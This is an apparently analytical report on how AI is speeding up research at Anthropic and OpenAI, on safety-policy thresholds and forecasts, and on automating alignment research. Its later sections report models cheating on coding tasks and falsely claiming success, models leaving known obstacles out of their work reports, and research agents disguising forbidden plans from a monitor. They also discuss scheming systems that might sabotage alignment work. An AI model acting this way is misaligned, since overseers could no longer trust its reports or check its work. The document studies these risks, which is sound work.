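Cotra settles on an uplift of about 10, but stresses that it could plausibly be much higher or lower. She finds it striking that Anthropic's staff reported an uplift of about 12 in informal polls. The two numbers come from different sources, but the model could have produced almost anything from 2 to 25 with defensible inputs, so its agreement with the polls is only weak evidence for either number. METR's trials of developers also showed problems with such polls.

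A smaller uplift could also explain most of the acceleration. In July, Kwa estimated the uplift from coding agents at about 2.5, based on code that Anthropic's staff had merged between April and June. Under Cotra's first two steps, that would raise the overall pace by a factor of only 1.3 to 1.4. Staff had since received better models, and The Indian Express reports that the uplift they claimed in autumn was twice what they had claimed with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. If the true uplift also doubled, from 2.5 to 5, the overall pace would be 1.6 to 1.8 times the old one, close to METR's estimate of AI's contribution. Staff would then have overestimated their uplift by a factor of 2.4 both times. Diminishing returns would push the required uplift above 5, but probably not far above it if AI had made a large difference for only a few months.

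METR's result makes it hard to argue that AI has barely sped up research at Anthropic, unless the AECI is badly misleading. But it doesn't confirm that researchers there are ten or twelve times as productive.

### Thresholds in the safety policies

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards the company plans for increasingly capable models, includes a threshold based on the pace of progress. According to Cotra, the version that took effect in July 2026 sets two conditions for "dramatic acceleration". Anthropic must observe or expect that overall capabilities are advancing twice as fast as the fastest rate they sustained before AI contributed much to the research. The doubling must also plausibly come from AI automating the research rather than from faster growth in computing power or other inputs. Rodriguez explains that by the time Anthropic reaches this threshold,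 it plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its AI development.

Anthropic said in its public risk report of August 2026 that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. A private version that METR read was less definite. Its central estimate was just under a factor of two, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* by the consultant Brinsa (2026). Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the true factor was above two. METR used the private figures to calculate that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

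METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed what it calls the early-warning threshold. It also says that the public report understated the acceleration overall. This is a serious criticism because readers of the public report would have thought that Anthropic was clearly below the threshold, when its own staff were unsure whether it was.

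In early November, Anthropic wrote in the prospectus for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already met it. METR's central estimate is a factor of about two. The policy also counts a doubling that the company expects but has not yet observed, and this condition is easier to meet when nobody can identify a future bottleneck.

There are grounds for disagreeing with her. The policy compares current progress with the fastest earlier rate that lasted, while METR compared it with the average rate of an earlier period. A faster baseline would lower the factor. METR's estimate also covers only well-specified tasks, while the policy concerns capabilities overall. The second condition could matter too. If it requires AI alone to have doubled the pace, then a rise to 1.9 times the earlier pace, with AI causing 80% of the increase, falls short, and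 the total would have to reach 2.25 times. If AI only has to be the main reason for a doubling, the condition is probably met.

The pace of progress could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the old one, so the evidence can't show whether Anthropic has reached the rule's threshold of 2, and the decision is left largely to the company. The danger the rule is meant to address is almost the same at 1.9 as at 2.1. Anthropic could avoid this problem by having the safeguards ready before the estimate gets this close to 2, which the policy's wording about expected progress allows.

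OpenAI uses a different threshold, set out in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. Under the April 2025 version, a model reaches the High level for self-improvement if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. GPT-6.2 Astra reached the High level on 17 November 2026.

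This test measures how much help researchers get, so a company could pass it without any measurable change in the pace of progress. It is also probably easier to pass than Anthropic's. If such an assistant doubled every researcher's labour, which is a generous assumption for one that only does engineering, Cotra's first two steps imply that overall progress would be 1.2 to 1.3 times as fast as before. An assistant that runs in many copies day and night could speed up progress more, but the definition doesn't require that.

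The next level, Critical, is much further away. The 2025 framework defines it as fully automated AI research. One sign of it would be that, for several months, models improve by a generation in a fifth of the time that took in 2024. If training compute grew no faster than before, algorithms would have to improve seven to nine times as fast to reach that pace. On Cotra's assumption about experiments, that would take 49 to 81 times the labour, without accounting for ideas getting harder to find. People who direct and check each step could hardly work that fast, so reaching this pace would probably require either systems that run most of the research themselves or far more computing power for experiments.

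## How the forecasts compare with what happened

Three of the companies' forecasts had reached their deadlines by December 2026: Dario Amodei's two predictions about code and OpenAI's target for an automated research intern. The rest run into 2027 or 2028, but there is already enough evidence to assess most of them provisionally.

### The companies' record

In March 2025 Amodei said that AI would write 90% of code by that September and might write essentially all of it by March 2026. As a forecast about the whole software industry, this was wrong. Even Google, which builds some of the most capable models, has since reported that AI writes only 75% of its new code.

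Anthropic itself came closer to Amodei's forecast. Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, said in January 2026 that AI generated "pretty much 100%" of the company's code, according to Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026). Anthropic's published figure for May was more than 80% of merged code. The two figures may not conflict, since Cherny may have counted differently and "more than 80%" has no upper limit, but the published figure comes from an actual count. It suggests that Amodei was roughly right about Anthropic but that his dates were too early.

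Amodei made a more ambitious forecast at Davos in January 2026, saying that AI would handle most software engineering from start to finish within six to twelve months. The later date, January 2027, hasn't passed, but in August Claude led only 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development and did none of it autonomously. The share may be higher for engineering alone, but it would still have to rise a lot in five months, and most other companies are probably further behind.

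Anthropic's forecast of "powerful AI" by late 2026 or early 2027 looks most accurate in mathematics. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes frontier models as superhuman at mathematics and parts of theoretical physics. It also reports that one of Anthropic's mathematicians claimed in November to have used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in the field. But Anthropic predicted systems at the level of Nobel Prize winners in most fields, and in METR's November tests, public models were still weaker at judgement than at coding. Anthropic's unreleased models may be better, but the forecast will probably be wrong about "most fields".

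OpenAI announced its research intern on time, using its own measurements and a definition that was easy to meet. ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) reports that the company is keeping its March 2028 goal.

### Independent forecasters

The AI Futures Project, a research group led by the former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, has moved its forecasts both earlier and later. In April 2025 it published AI 2027, a scenario summarised in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. In the scenario, coding agents start to speed up AI research substantially in 2027, AI passes human level in the middle of that year, and superintelligence arrives by early 2028.

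Eight months later, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had. In February 2026 the group graded its own scenario and found that progress had been about two thirds as fast as predicted. Observer reports that the group then expected AGI between 2029 and 2032.

By April, AI Futures Project was moving its forecasts earlier again because coding agents had improved faster than it expected. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) calculates that an "automated coder", meaning AI that fully automates coding, will arrive in 2028 if events continue at about 65% of the scenario's pace. In the scenario, AI passes the human level about 26 months after publication. At 65% of that pace it would take about 40 months, which moves the date from mid-2027 to August 2028.

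In November, METR's report on Anthropic led forecasters to move their dates much closer still. Eli Lifland, one of the group's forecasters, moved his median date for a "superhuman AI researcher", which could take over AI research, from about 2030 to 2027. Mowshowitz writes in *Quickly, There’s No Time* that all the group's forecasters now expect such a system in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They also see a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Kokotajlo had put the chance of the recent acceleration at only about 4%.

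In December, the group had pushed its forecast later largely because it lowered its estimate of how much AI would speed up research before it could fully automate coding. METR found that kind of speed-up at Anthropic. A large revision was therefore reasonable, but a median that moves by three years after one report could easily move again. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. According to Rodriguez, the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris gives about a one in three chance that AI companies will build superintelligence, a more demanding milestone, within the next year.

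Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026, while METR's estimate for Anthropic was about two. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd, who founded the AI safety organisation 80,000 Hours, reports that Greenblatt thought in the spring that AI had made researchers' labour about 1.6 times as productive. Todd converts this into overall progress about 1.2 times as fast, which fits Greenblatt's prediction.

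Greenblatt now says he was seriously wrong, but the size of his error is uncertain. The philosopher Toby Ord points out that Mythos Preview came from a much bigger training run, which usually brings a one-time jump in ability. After adjusting for that jump, Anthropic's scores show progress only about 1.4 times as fast as before, close to the top of Greenblatt's range. Shlegeris replies that METR based its conclusion mainly on other evidence, which Anthropic redacted. Greenblatt's forecast may have been about right for OpenAI. Mother Jones reports that the company's own research, published in November, found only a small increase in the rate of progress on a similar measure.

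Larger groups of forecasters gave later dates, although before METR's report. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts in April and May 2026. Their median date for AGI, assuming it arrives this century, was 2050. The survey defined AGI as AI that beats highly skilled professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute thought recent benchmark results showed that the median expert was underestimating progress. In July 2026, the community on Metaculus, a public forecasting website, forecast a weak form of general AI for August 2028 and a stronger one for October 2032. Neither group was specifically forecasting automated AI research, which could arrive well before AI that can do every office job.

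### The scorecard

| Forecaster | Made | Claim | Deadline | Outcome by December 2026 | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | March 2025 | Time horizon doubles about every seven months, reaching a month of work | Mid-2029 | Ahead of schedule | METR measures it; outsiders have re-analysed the data |
| Dario Amodei | March 2025 | AI writes 90% of code | September 2025 | Missed for the industry, probably late at Anthropic | No |
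| Dario Amodei | March 2025 | AI may write essentially all code | March 2026 | Missed for the industry, close at Anthropic | No |
| Anthropic | March 2025 | "Powerful AI", at Nobel level in most fields | Early 2027 | Open, but unlikely | Only for some abilities |
| AI Futures Project | April 2025 | Coding agents substantially speed up AI research | 2027 | Early at Anthropic, unclear at OpenAI | Yes, by METR at Anthropic |
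| OpenAI | October 2025 | Automated research intern | September 2026 | Met under OpenAI's own definition | No |
| OpenAI | October 2025 | Automated AI researcher | March 2028 | Open | Not yet |
| Dario Amodei | January 2026 | AI handles most software engineering end to end | July 2026 to January 2027 | Open, but far off in August | No |
| Ryan Greenblatt | Before November 2026 | Speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times | End of 2026 | Too low at Anthropic, perhaps right at OpenAI | Yes, by METR at Anthropic |
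| AI Futures Project | April 2026 | Automated coder, at 65% of the scenario's pace | 2028 | Open | Not yet |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | Open | Not yet |

METR provided the main outside check, and it depended on Anthropic for access. Mother Jones reports that one person who co-wrote METR's assessment declined a job offer from Anthropic during the project. METR disclosed this and has changed its rules so that anyone who receives such an offer must now withdraw. METR's check is better than none, but it is much less independent than a bank inspection, the comparison Anthropic likes to use.

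### Why forecasts about research are harder to grade

Forecasts about measurable tasks did fairly well, and some were too cautious. If the time horizon had doubled every seven months from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 60 minutes in February 2025, it would have reached about 3.3 hours a year later. METR measured about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and even the lower end of the confidence interval was five hours. There is no similar measure of how close AI is to doing research alone.

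Loose definitions cause part of the difficulty. OpenAI could declare its intern finished because it had never said how often the system must succeed. But stricter definitions don't fully solve the problem. Kirgis and colleagues gave agents a fixed question, a fixed deadline and an expert reviewer, which made the result easy to grade, and the agents clearly failed.

Benchmarks also favour tasks that a program can check. Naam used data from inside Google and OpenAI to estimate the length of real research tasks that models complete successfully 80% of the time. He got about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting the OpenAI figure upwards for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Benchmark scores imply about six hours for Google and nine for OpenAI, which are 41 and 33 times as long.

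Naam's comparison may exaggerate the gap. Researchers choose what to give an agent, and as agents improve, researchers probably give them harder work of the same length. Benchmarks can also understate models' abilities. METR noted that growth in AI's mathematics scores had not sped up much, even while models were helping to solve problems that mathematicians had been unable to solve for decades.

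Even so, real gaps in judgement and reliability seem to explain most of the difference. These gaps appear in tests that don't rely on automatic scores, including the expert reviews by Kirgis and colleagues and METR's assessment of AI-designed evaluations. OpenAI's researchers also had to intervene in most of the longer tasks its agents completed. In the statement printed by ETV Bharat, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarised METR's view by saying that AI "can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own".

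Lifland and his colleagues calculate that AI-driven acceleration at Anthropic is five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. Naam finds that the scenario overestimates by more than a hundredfold the length of real tasks that AI can do. The findings come from different companies, but both could be true, because a researcher who gives AI dozens of 15-minute tasks a day can work much faster without delegating a whole project. Faster progress should bring an automated researcher sooner, but the acceleration is weak evidence that one is close.

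### The case for and against March 2028

OpenAI says it is "making strong progress" towards its target, according to The Indian Express. In the fifteen months that remain, its agents have to go from tasks that take hours to projects that take weeks, with much less help and better judgement about when to change course.

Coding agents' reports on their work also have to be reliable, because nobody can supervise a project from an account that leaves out the problems. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's finding that both of its latest models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles from these reports.

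Anthropic's R&D Automation Index provides the most direct argument that this is possible. Mowshowitz reports that Todd extrapolated the company's data and concluded that Claude would be leading its internal research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. The published figures are consistent with these dates. Claude's share of work at the "leads" level rose from about 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August, about four percentage points a month. A straight line through those points passes 50% in February 2027 and 90% late that year. An S-shaped curve, which often describes how a technology spreads, passes 50% in October 2026 and 90% by about February 2027.

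Two points can't show which curve is right, or whether either will continue. The remaining 10% could also be the decisions about what to try next, which all the other work depends on. OpenAI's target allows human supervision, so it may not require the top level of the index, where AI works autonomously. But the share at that level was zero in August, so there is no trend to extrapolate.

The disagreement is partly about whether long tasks require new abilities. Todd notes that many people expect that an AI system that has learned to plan and correct its errors over several weeks will also manage several months. A reader of his spring essay objected that people don't work this way, since a junior programmer who becomes good at tasks of a few weeks isn't automatically able to plan and guide a huge project over several years. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, made a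 related point to ABC News, saying that years of experiments in having AI train and improve AI had brought minor improvements but no big creative leaps.

Naam estimates that OpenAI's 80% horizon on real work was 16 minutes in October 2026. If it doubles every four months, as the benchmark horizon has, it would reach roughly five hours in March 2028. On METR's tasks, 50% horizons have been four to ten times as long as 80% horizons, so the same system would succeed half the time on tasks of 20 to 50 hours. To reach a month of work at 50% by then, the horizon would have to double every ten to twelve weeks. According to Naam, the real-work horizon grew far more slowly than the benchmark trend from June to October. Four months of data are not conclusive, but they make a month-long horizon by March 2028 look difficult to reach.

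Computing power could also become a limit. *METR Time Horizons* predicts that horizon growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of spending on computing power. A company that spends 1% of its training budget on reinforcement learning can do ten times as much of it by raising the total budget by 9%. If it already spends half, the same increase requires a budget 5.5 times as large. No slowdown was obvious by November, but METR had too few hard tasks to detect one easily.

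The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whom Naam cites, think faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the recent acceleration. METR's finding about training compute doesn't rule this out. If the economists are right, progress would slow when spending does. Todd reported in the spring that the price of computing power had risen 30% in four months, after years of falling by about 30% a year, which suggests demand was already growing faster than supply.

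Developers might also slow down on purpose. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported Amodei's call for a voluntary slowdown, while President Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed. A six-month pause would take up 40% of the time left before March 2028.

OpenAI will probably be able to announce something called an automated AI researcher by then, because it will again decide what counts. OpenAI seems less likely than not to have a system by that date that reliably carries out research projects lasting several weeks. The chance of that should rise if OpenAI's progress starts to accelerate as much as Anthropic's apparently has.

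### Evidence to look for in 2027

| Observation | Would support the March 2028 target | Would support the sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Automation Index | Claude leads over half the work by mid-2027, and does some of it autonomously | The share levels off below half, with nothing autonomous |
| 80% horizon on real work at OpenAI | A working day or more by December | Three hours or less by December |
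| Tasks that take a person several days | Agents finish most of them without intervention | People still intervene in most successful tasks |
| Papers on unpublished research questions | Expert reviewers accept some of them | Reviewers reject them for the same reasons as in 2026 |
| Best score on Epoch's public index | Rises by 25 points or more in a year | Rises by 14 to 16 points, as before |
| Slower growth in spending on computing power | Progress stays fast | Progress slows too |

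Another famous proof would be weaker evidence than any of these, because proofs are easy to check. Single results can also mislead. In spring 2026, Todd wanted to see whether Mythos Preview would reach an 80% time horizon of six hours, which would have meant six months of progress in two months. According to Naam, it reached about four hours. That was a reason to doubt the acceleration, and results from Anthropic's public models alone never settled the question. The evidence that the faster pace had lasted came from its unreleased models.

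## When alignment research would have to succeed

The bet on automated alignment research could still succeed if OpenAI misses its March 2028 target for an automated AI researcher. A delay would postpone that research, but it would probably also postpone the much more capable systems that the research has to make safe. It matters more that the research succeeds before those systems are built than that it succeeds by a particular date.

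### The timing argument

For the bet to pay off, developers have to do three things:

1. Align an AI system well enough to trust it with alignment research. It can have flaws, as long as they don't spoil the research.
2. Have the system do the research, and check the results carefully enough to rely on them.
3. Finish both before AI systems that work on capabilities can turn out new models faster than anyone can check them.

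In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), of the UK's AI Security Institute, describe the plan as a chain. One generation of AI agents works with human researchers to assess whether the next is safe to deploy. If the evidence is good enough, the developer deploys the new agents, which then help to assess the generation after that. Each generation therefore has its own deadline, and small risks add up. If each assessment has an independent 5% chance of wrongly approving a dangerous model, the chance of at least one such mistake in ten assessments is about 40%.

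OpenAI's targets for the intern and the automated researcher are 18 months apart. METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had become about twice as fast, but would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. At twice the speed, 18 months of progress would take about 9 months. At 1.3 times it would take about 14, and at 3 times about 6. Human review would still take as long as before. METR's staff needed eleven weeks to assess how quickly Anthropic's models were improving, and deciding whether a new model is safe enough to do alignment research could easily take longer.

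| Pace compared with before | Time for 18 months of progress | Date reached | Eleven-week reviews that fit, one after another |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 months | March 2028 | 7 |
| 1.3 | 14 months | November 2027 | 5 |
| 2 | 9 months | June 2027 | 3 |
| 3 | 6 months | March 2027 | 2 |

If progress continued at twice the old pace, OpenAI would reach the level it plans for March 2028 in June 2027. That is one month before the July 2027 deadline it once gave its Superalignment team.

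Suppose a company finishes a new generation of models every six months and spends 11 weeks reviewing each one. That leaves 15 weeks to fix whatever the reviewers find before the next generation is ready. At twice the pace, it has 2 weeks, and at three times the pace, the next generation is ready before the review ends. More reviewers would help where they can divide the work. AI systems could do some of the checking, but then the review is only as good as those systems.

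The table may overstate the effect for OpenAI. In October 2025 the company already expected its AI interns to accelerate its research, so the March 2028 target may include some acceleration. If OpenAI planned for 1.3 times the old pace but reached 2 times, the 18 months would shrink to about 12, not 9. In addition, the estimates come from Anthropic, while OpenAI's own research found only a small increase in its rate of progress. Even so, anyone planning alignment research around March 2028 should allow for an earlier date.

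### The case for the bet

In 2025 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argued for the bet in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* He starts from Leike's minimal viable product, which he takes to mean AI that can safely do all the thinking in alignment research at least as well as top human experts. Building this can't be harder than building an aligned superintelligence, which could do the same job. So if humans could solve the whole problem alone, they could also build the AI researcher first and finish the work with its help. They might be able to build it even if they couldn't solve the rest without it.

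This argument covers what is possible but not how companies behave. A company that expects future AI systems to solve alignment may put less work into the problem now. Carlsmith lists complacency among his practical worries about the plan.

Carlsmith also expects that if AI systems do the capability research while alignment research still depends on a small number of people, those people will run out of time. Most people who imagine superintelligence already assume that automated researchers will help build it, so he finds it natural to plan for them to help with alignment too.

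AI systems could continue their alignment research while people evaluate it and step in only when they find a problem. Even if the research failed, it might produce evidence that alignment is too hard to solve in time, which would strengthen the case for slowing down.

OpenAI argues that an automated AI researcher can also do alignment research, and that capable, aligned systems could help secure critical infrastructure and defend against dangerous AI agents. But a company gets these benefits only if it assigns the systems to that work, and commercial pressure will often favour capabilities research.

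Carlsmith thinks the plan has "a real shot" if developers can evaluate the research, keep AI systems from undermining it, and invest enough time, staff and computing power. He thinks they could plausibly fail at any of the three.

### Results that look right but are wrong

Bowkis and colleagues argue that the bet could fail even if no AI system tries to sabotage it. A developer could end up with a lot of convincing evidence for deploying a model that is in fact dangerous.

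The concern is with tasks that lack a clear test of success and that people misjudge in systematic ways. Deciding whether a very capable model is aligned is one. Nobody can safely put the model in a position to cause a disaster and see what it does, so researchers have to rely on substitutes, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, and then judge how much the results reveal about the real system.

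Combining the evidence is also difficult. Suppose each of five tests has a 20% chance of missing a dangerous model. If the tests are independent, all five will miss it only about once in 3,000 cases. If they share a false assumption and always fail together, all five will miss it once in every five cases. A developer that wrongly treated the tests as independent would underestimate this risk by a factor of about 600, even if it had reported every result correctly.

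Leike replied in 2022 that people would have the same trouble judging proposals from humans. Bowkis and colleagues accept that human research contains such errors, but expect errors in AI research to be harder to catch. Training an AI system to win human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. Copies of one model also share blind spots, so their results are less independent than those of separate human teams. AI systems also make mistakes that reviewers wouldn't think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file `scheming_test.py` and so reveal to the model that it is being tested.

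Carlsmith argues that people can evaluate much of alignment research fairly well. He distinguishes work measured by a number that goes up or down, ordinary science with experiments and mathematics, and conceptual work that people can judge only by thinking about it. Much of alignment research is ordinary science, which people have a good record of evaluating. AI systems could do a huge amount of this science before the conceptual work, including experiments on how to check the conceptual work. For instance, researchers could train a system on tasks that people can grade and study how it behaves on tasks that are harder to grade.

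Bowkis and colleagues also regard this approach as one of the two leading candidates, along with using AI systems to help people grade difficult work, for example by breaking it into smaller pieces. They think both approaches have unsolved problems. Pieces that are each easy to check can still rest on the same false assumption, and researchers have to predict how a system will generalise to tasks where they can't measure its performance.

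Carlsmith seems right about most of the daily work, such as running experiments and improving tests. His argument is weaker for the decision to deploy a model, because that decision always involves judging what the experiments did not cover.

### Capability research is easier to score

Even if AI systems can do good alignment research, they may automate capability research sooner. A capability team can train a model, measure its score, change something and try again, while an alignment team often has no comparable score. If AI speeds up capability research fivefold and alignment research only twofold, alignment research will fall further behind despite moving faster than before.

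Carlsmith replies that capability research also includes work that is hard to evaluate, so companies will need better ways to evaluate AI research in general and have strong commercial reasons to develop them. The test by Kirgis and colleagues gives this reply some support, because the agents failed at open-ended research that had little to do with safety.

But Carlsmith thinks this reassurance is limited. Mistakes in other fields may do less harm, so companies may accept evaluation methods that aren't reliable enough for alignment. Capability research could also be automated well before most other science, which would leave little time to borrow better methods from other fields. And if most progress in capabilities is incremental, as Anthropic argues, companies may not need to solve the evaluation problem to keep speeding up. The reply therefore answers this objection less well than it answers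 the previous one.

### AI researchers that can't be trusted

Scheming means strategically pursuing a hidden objective. A scheming AI system might sabotage alignment research or deliberately underperform at it. Carlsmith points out that this would also weaken the comparison with other fields, since such a system could work well on capabilities and badly on alignment.

He describes three possible ways out. Scheming may not arise in the systems that developers want to use, developers may detect and prevent it, or they may get good research even from a scheming system. He finds the last option "quite scary", because people would have to judge the work without trusting its source at all.

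An AI system can be a poor research assistant without scheming. Bowkis and colleagues cite company tests with impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of samples. Checking the models' work would help, but newer models are becoming harder to monitor, according to an essay by OpenAI's chief scientist that Kahn reports on.

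The remedy works best when people can verify a result without relying on the agent's account of it. That again favours measurable work, which is where the best evidence for the bet comes from.

### Ten alignment failures

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner reported a large test of automated alignment researchers. Two of the three were at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to train small, openly available language models out of ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, revealing private information, and sycophancy, which here means agreeing with a user's false belief.

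For each behaviour, other agents first surveyed the literature. Five researcher agents then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. On sycophancy, a typical round went like this:

1. An agent reads the survey and the other agents' results, then proposes a method, such as having the small model write non-sycophantic answers and training it on them.
2. It describes the method in a short paper before seeing any results, so that it can't change the explanation afterwards.
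3. A separate AI monitor reads the code and rejects it if it breaks the rules. Methods may not use test questions or copy answers from a stronger model.
4. The agent trains the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip.
5. A separate program scores the model and shares the result with all five agents.

The score is the share of the possible improvement that the training achieved. If a model behaved well on 40% of a benchmark before training and 70% after, training closed half the gap to a perfect score. Each behaviour had three to five benchmarks, and Chen and colleagues combined them with a geometric mean, which is lower than an ordinary average when results are uneven. For example, closing 60%, 60% and 5% of the gap on three benchmarks gives an ordinary average of 42% but a geometric mean of 26%. If any benchmark fails to improve, the score is zero. A method also failed if it made the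 model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

The agents reduced all ten behaviours. The top method for each behaviour also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The selected methods still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and almost always reduced misbehaviour in longer conversations run by Petri, an automated auditing tool.

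Even when bad behaviour is "reduced", a lot of it can remain. In follow-up experiments on sycophancy, which tested which parts of the system mattered, the complete set of agents closed only 23% to 29% of the gap. The score fell when the agents couldn't read one another's results or when they had no literature survey, but each experiment was a single run, so the differences could be partly luck.

### The comparison with human researchers

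Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas, covering seven of the ten behaviours, from 28 people with an average of two and a half years' experience in AI safety. Each person had up to eight hours to develop an idea, which Chen and colleagues then implemented and tested. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven behaviours, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. On three of the seven, no human idea both scored above zero and left the model's other abilities intact.

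The agents and the humans worked under very unequal conditions. The agents could test an idea, see its score and improve it, while each human idea got a single attempt. The best AI result was the highest of roughly 150 scores, so some of its lead came from luck. Chen and colleagues don't treat the results as a direct comparison, and add that researchers at leading AI companies might have done better.

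Another experiment is more informative about what people still contribute. Chen and colleagues compared 30 new runs that started from the human ideas with 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction, and both groups did about equally well. Experienced researchers may therefore not need to supply the first idea for this kind of problem, but people still chose the behaviours, built the tests and wrote the rules.

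The agents were also cheaper, at about $4 an hour in model fees, while the researchers earned $150 an hour. Even if the agents' real costs were several times higher, a developer could afford far more of this research than with people alone.

Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of the agents' 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. In others, it imitated the format of a benchmark or disguised a forbidden plan so that the reviewer wouldn't recognize it. None of these attempts became a reported result. But the 2.4% includes only cheating that the monitor could find, so an AI system that was better at hiding its cheating would also produce a low count.

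### A weaker model that aligned a stronger one

Most of these experiments used a strong model to improve a much weaker one, but the alignment bet depends on weaker models improving stronger ones. Chen and colleagues also tested this by having Claude Sonnet 5 work on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which was slightly more capable and had not yet had most of its alignment training. Sonnet 5 could create training examples but couldn't invent new training methods, and it had to reduce all ten behaviours without making any of them significantly worse.

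In about 60 hours, it tried more than 50 solutions. The best one used around 2,400 training examples and scored 65% on the Petri audit. The released version of Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%.

This is the closest published test of one link in the chain, and the result is encouraging. However, Sonnet 5 was working directly to improve its Petri score, so the score probably overstates how good its solution is. Anthropic's full training also had to address problems outside the ten behaviours. The two models were very close in ability, at 156 and 158 on Epoch's index, so the result is weaker evidence about generations that are further apart.

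Other results from 2026 follow a similar pattern. Claude agents did very well at small scale on the weak-supervisor problem, where they had a score to improve, but models failed when METR asked them to design useful evaluations. Automated alignment researchers need tests to score their work, and AI systems don't yet seem ready to design those tests.

### Why measurable failures are the easier case

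Chen and colleagues chose behaviours that already had public benchmarks, so researchers knew what they were looking for and how to recognise an improvement. Work on these behaviours also took many slow rounds of trial and error, where agents can save the most human time. Fixed tests showed what worked, so people didn't have to rely on their own judgement of the agents' arguments. These are good reasons to automate this work first, but much of the remaining work lacks these advantages.

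The agents needed several tests to succeed, because when they improved a model on only one benchmark, the gains didn't carry over to others. Developers therefore need a varied set of tests for each failure, and they can't build one for a failure they haven't noticed. A new kind of misbehaviour might appear only in a more capable model, or be too rare in current models to seem worth measuring.

Failures that take a long time to appear are another problem. About 150 attempts at half an hour each take 75 hours of training, or 15 hours if five agents work in parallel. If a failure showed up only after an agent had worked for three days, the five agents would need 90 days for the same search. That would use half the time available if AI progress ran three times as fast as before. Chen and colleagues suggest that this delay might make alignment improve more slowly than capabilities. They propose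 training AI systems to predict which experiments are worth running.

They also didn't test whether the improvements last through further reinforcement learning on other tasks. This matters because companies keep training their models this way, which could bring the bad behaviour back.

Given these gaps, the results fit OpenAI's admission in September that it does "not yet know how to safely get all the way to aligned, full RSI". Alignment is also the part of a self-improving future that Anthropic is least sure about, according to Tom's Hardware. Well-aligned models might find new ways to keep their successors safe, or misalignment might grow from one generation to the next.

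### An extra year or two

Carlsmith writes that if alignment research is short of time, staff or computing power, developers simply have to provide more, and that this makes holding back capabilities extremely important.

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive called for more time before models reach critical levels of capability. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it to advance alignment. He thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers could have learned little about the dangers from such weak models, but that current models are capable enough to study. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he would also use the time for more careful operations, better testing and research into what happens inside models.

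Gaining an extra year would require a large slowdown. Suppose critical capability means the level OpenAI plans for March 2028, and that developers, progressing at twice the old pace, would reach it in nine months. To take 21 months instead, they would have to slow to about 86% of the old pace, giving up the whole speed-up from AI and a little more. Gaining two extra years would mean slowing to about 55%. Progress could still seem fast, as Amodei expects, because the old pace was already fast.

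Amodei's plan begins with outside evaluators working inside each company. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of unchecked progress, and governments would seek a wider agreement that includes authoritarian states. In November, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposing a law with speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He still called a complete pause infeasible and undesirable.

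Anthropic and OpenAI both committed to the evaluators. But Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies are not giving evaluators the same full access as an employee, partly to protect trade secrets. If evaluators can't see how a company trains its models, they can't easily confirm that it has slowed down.

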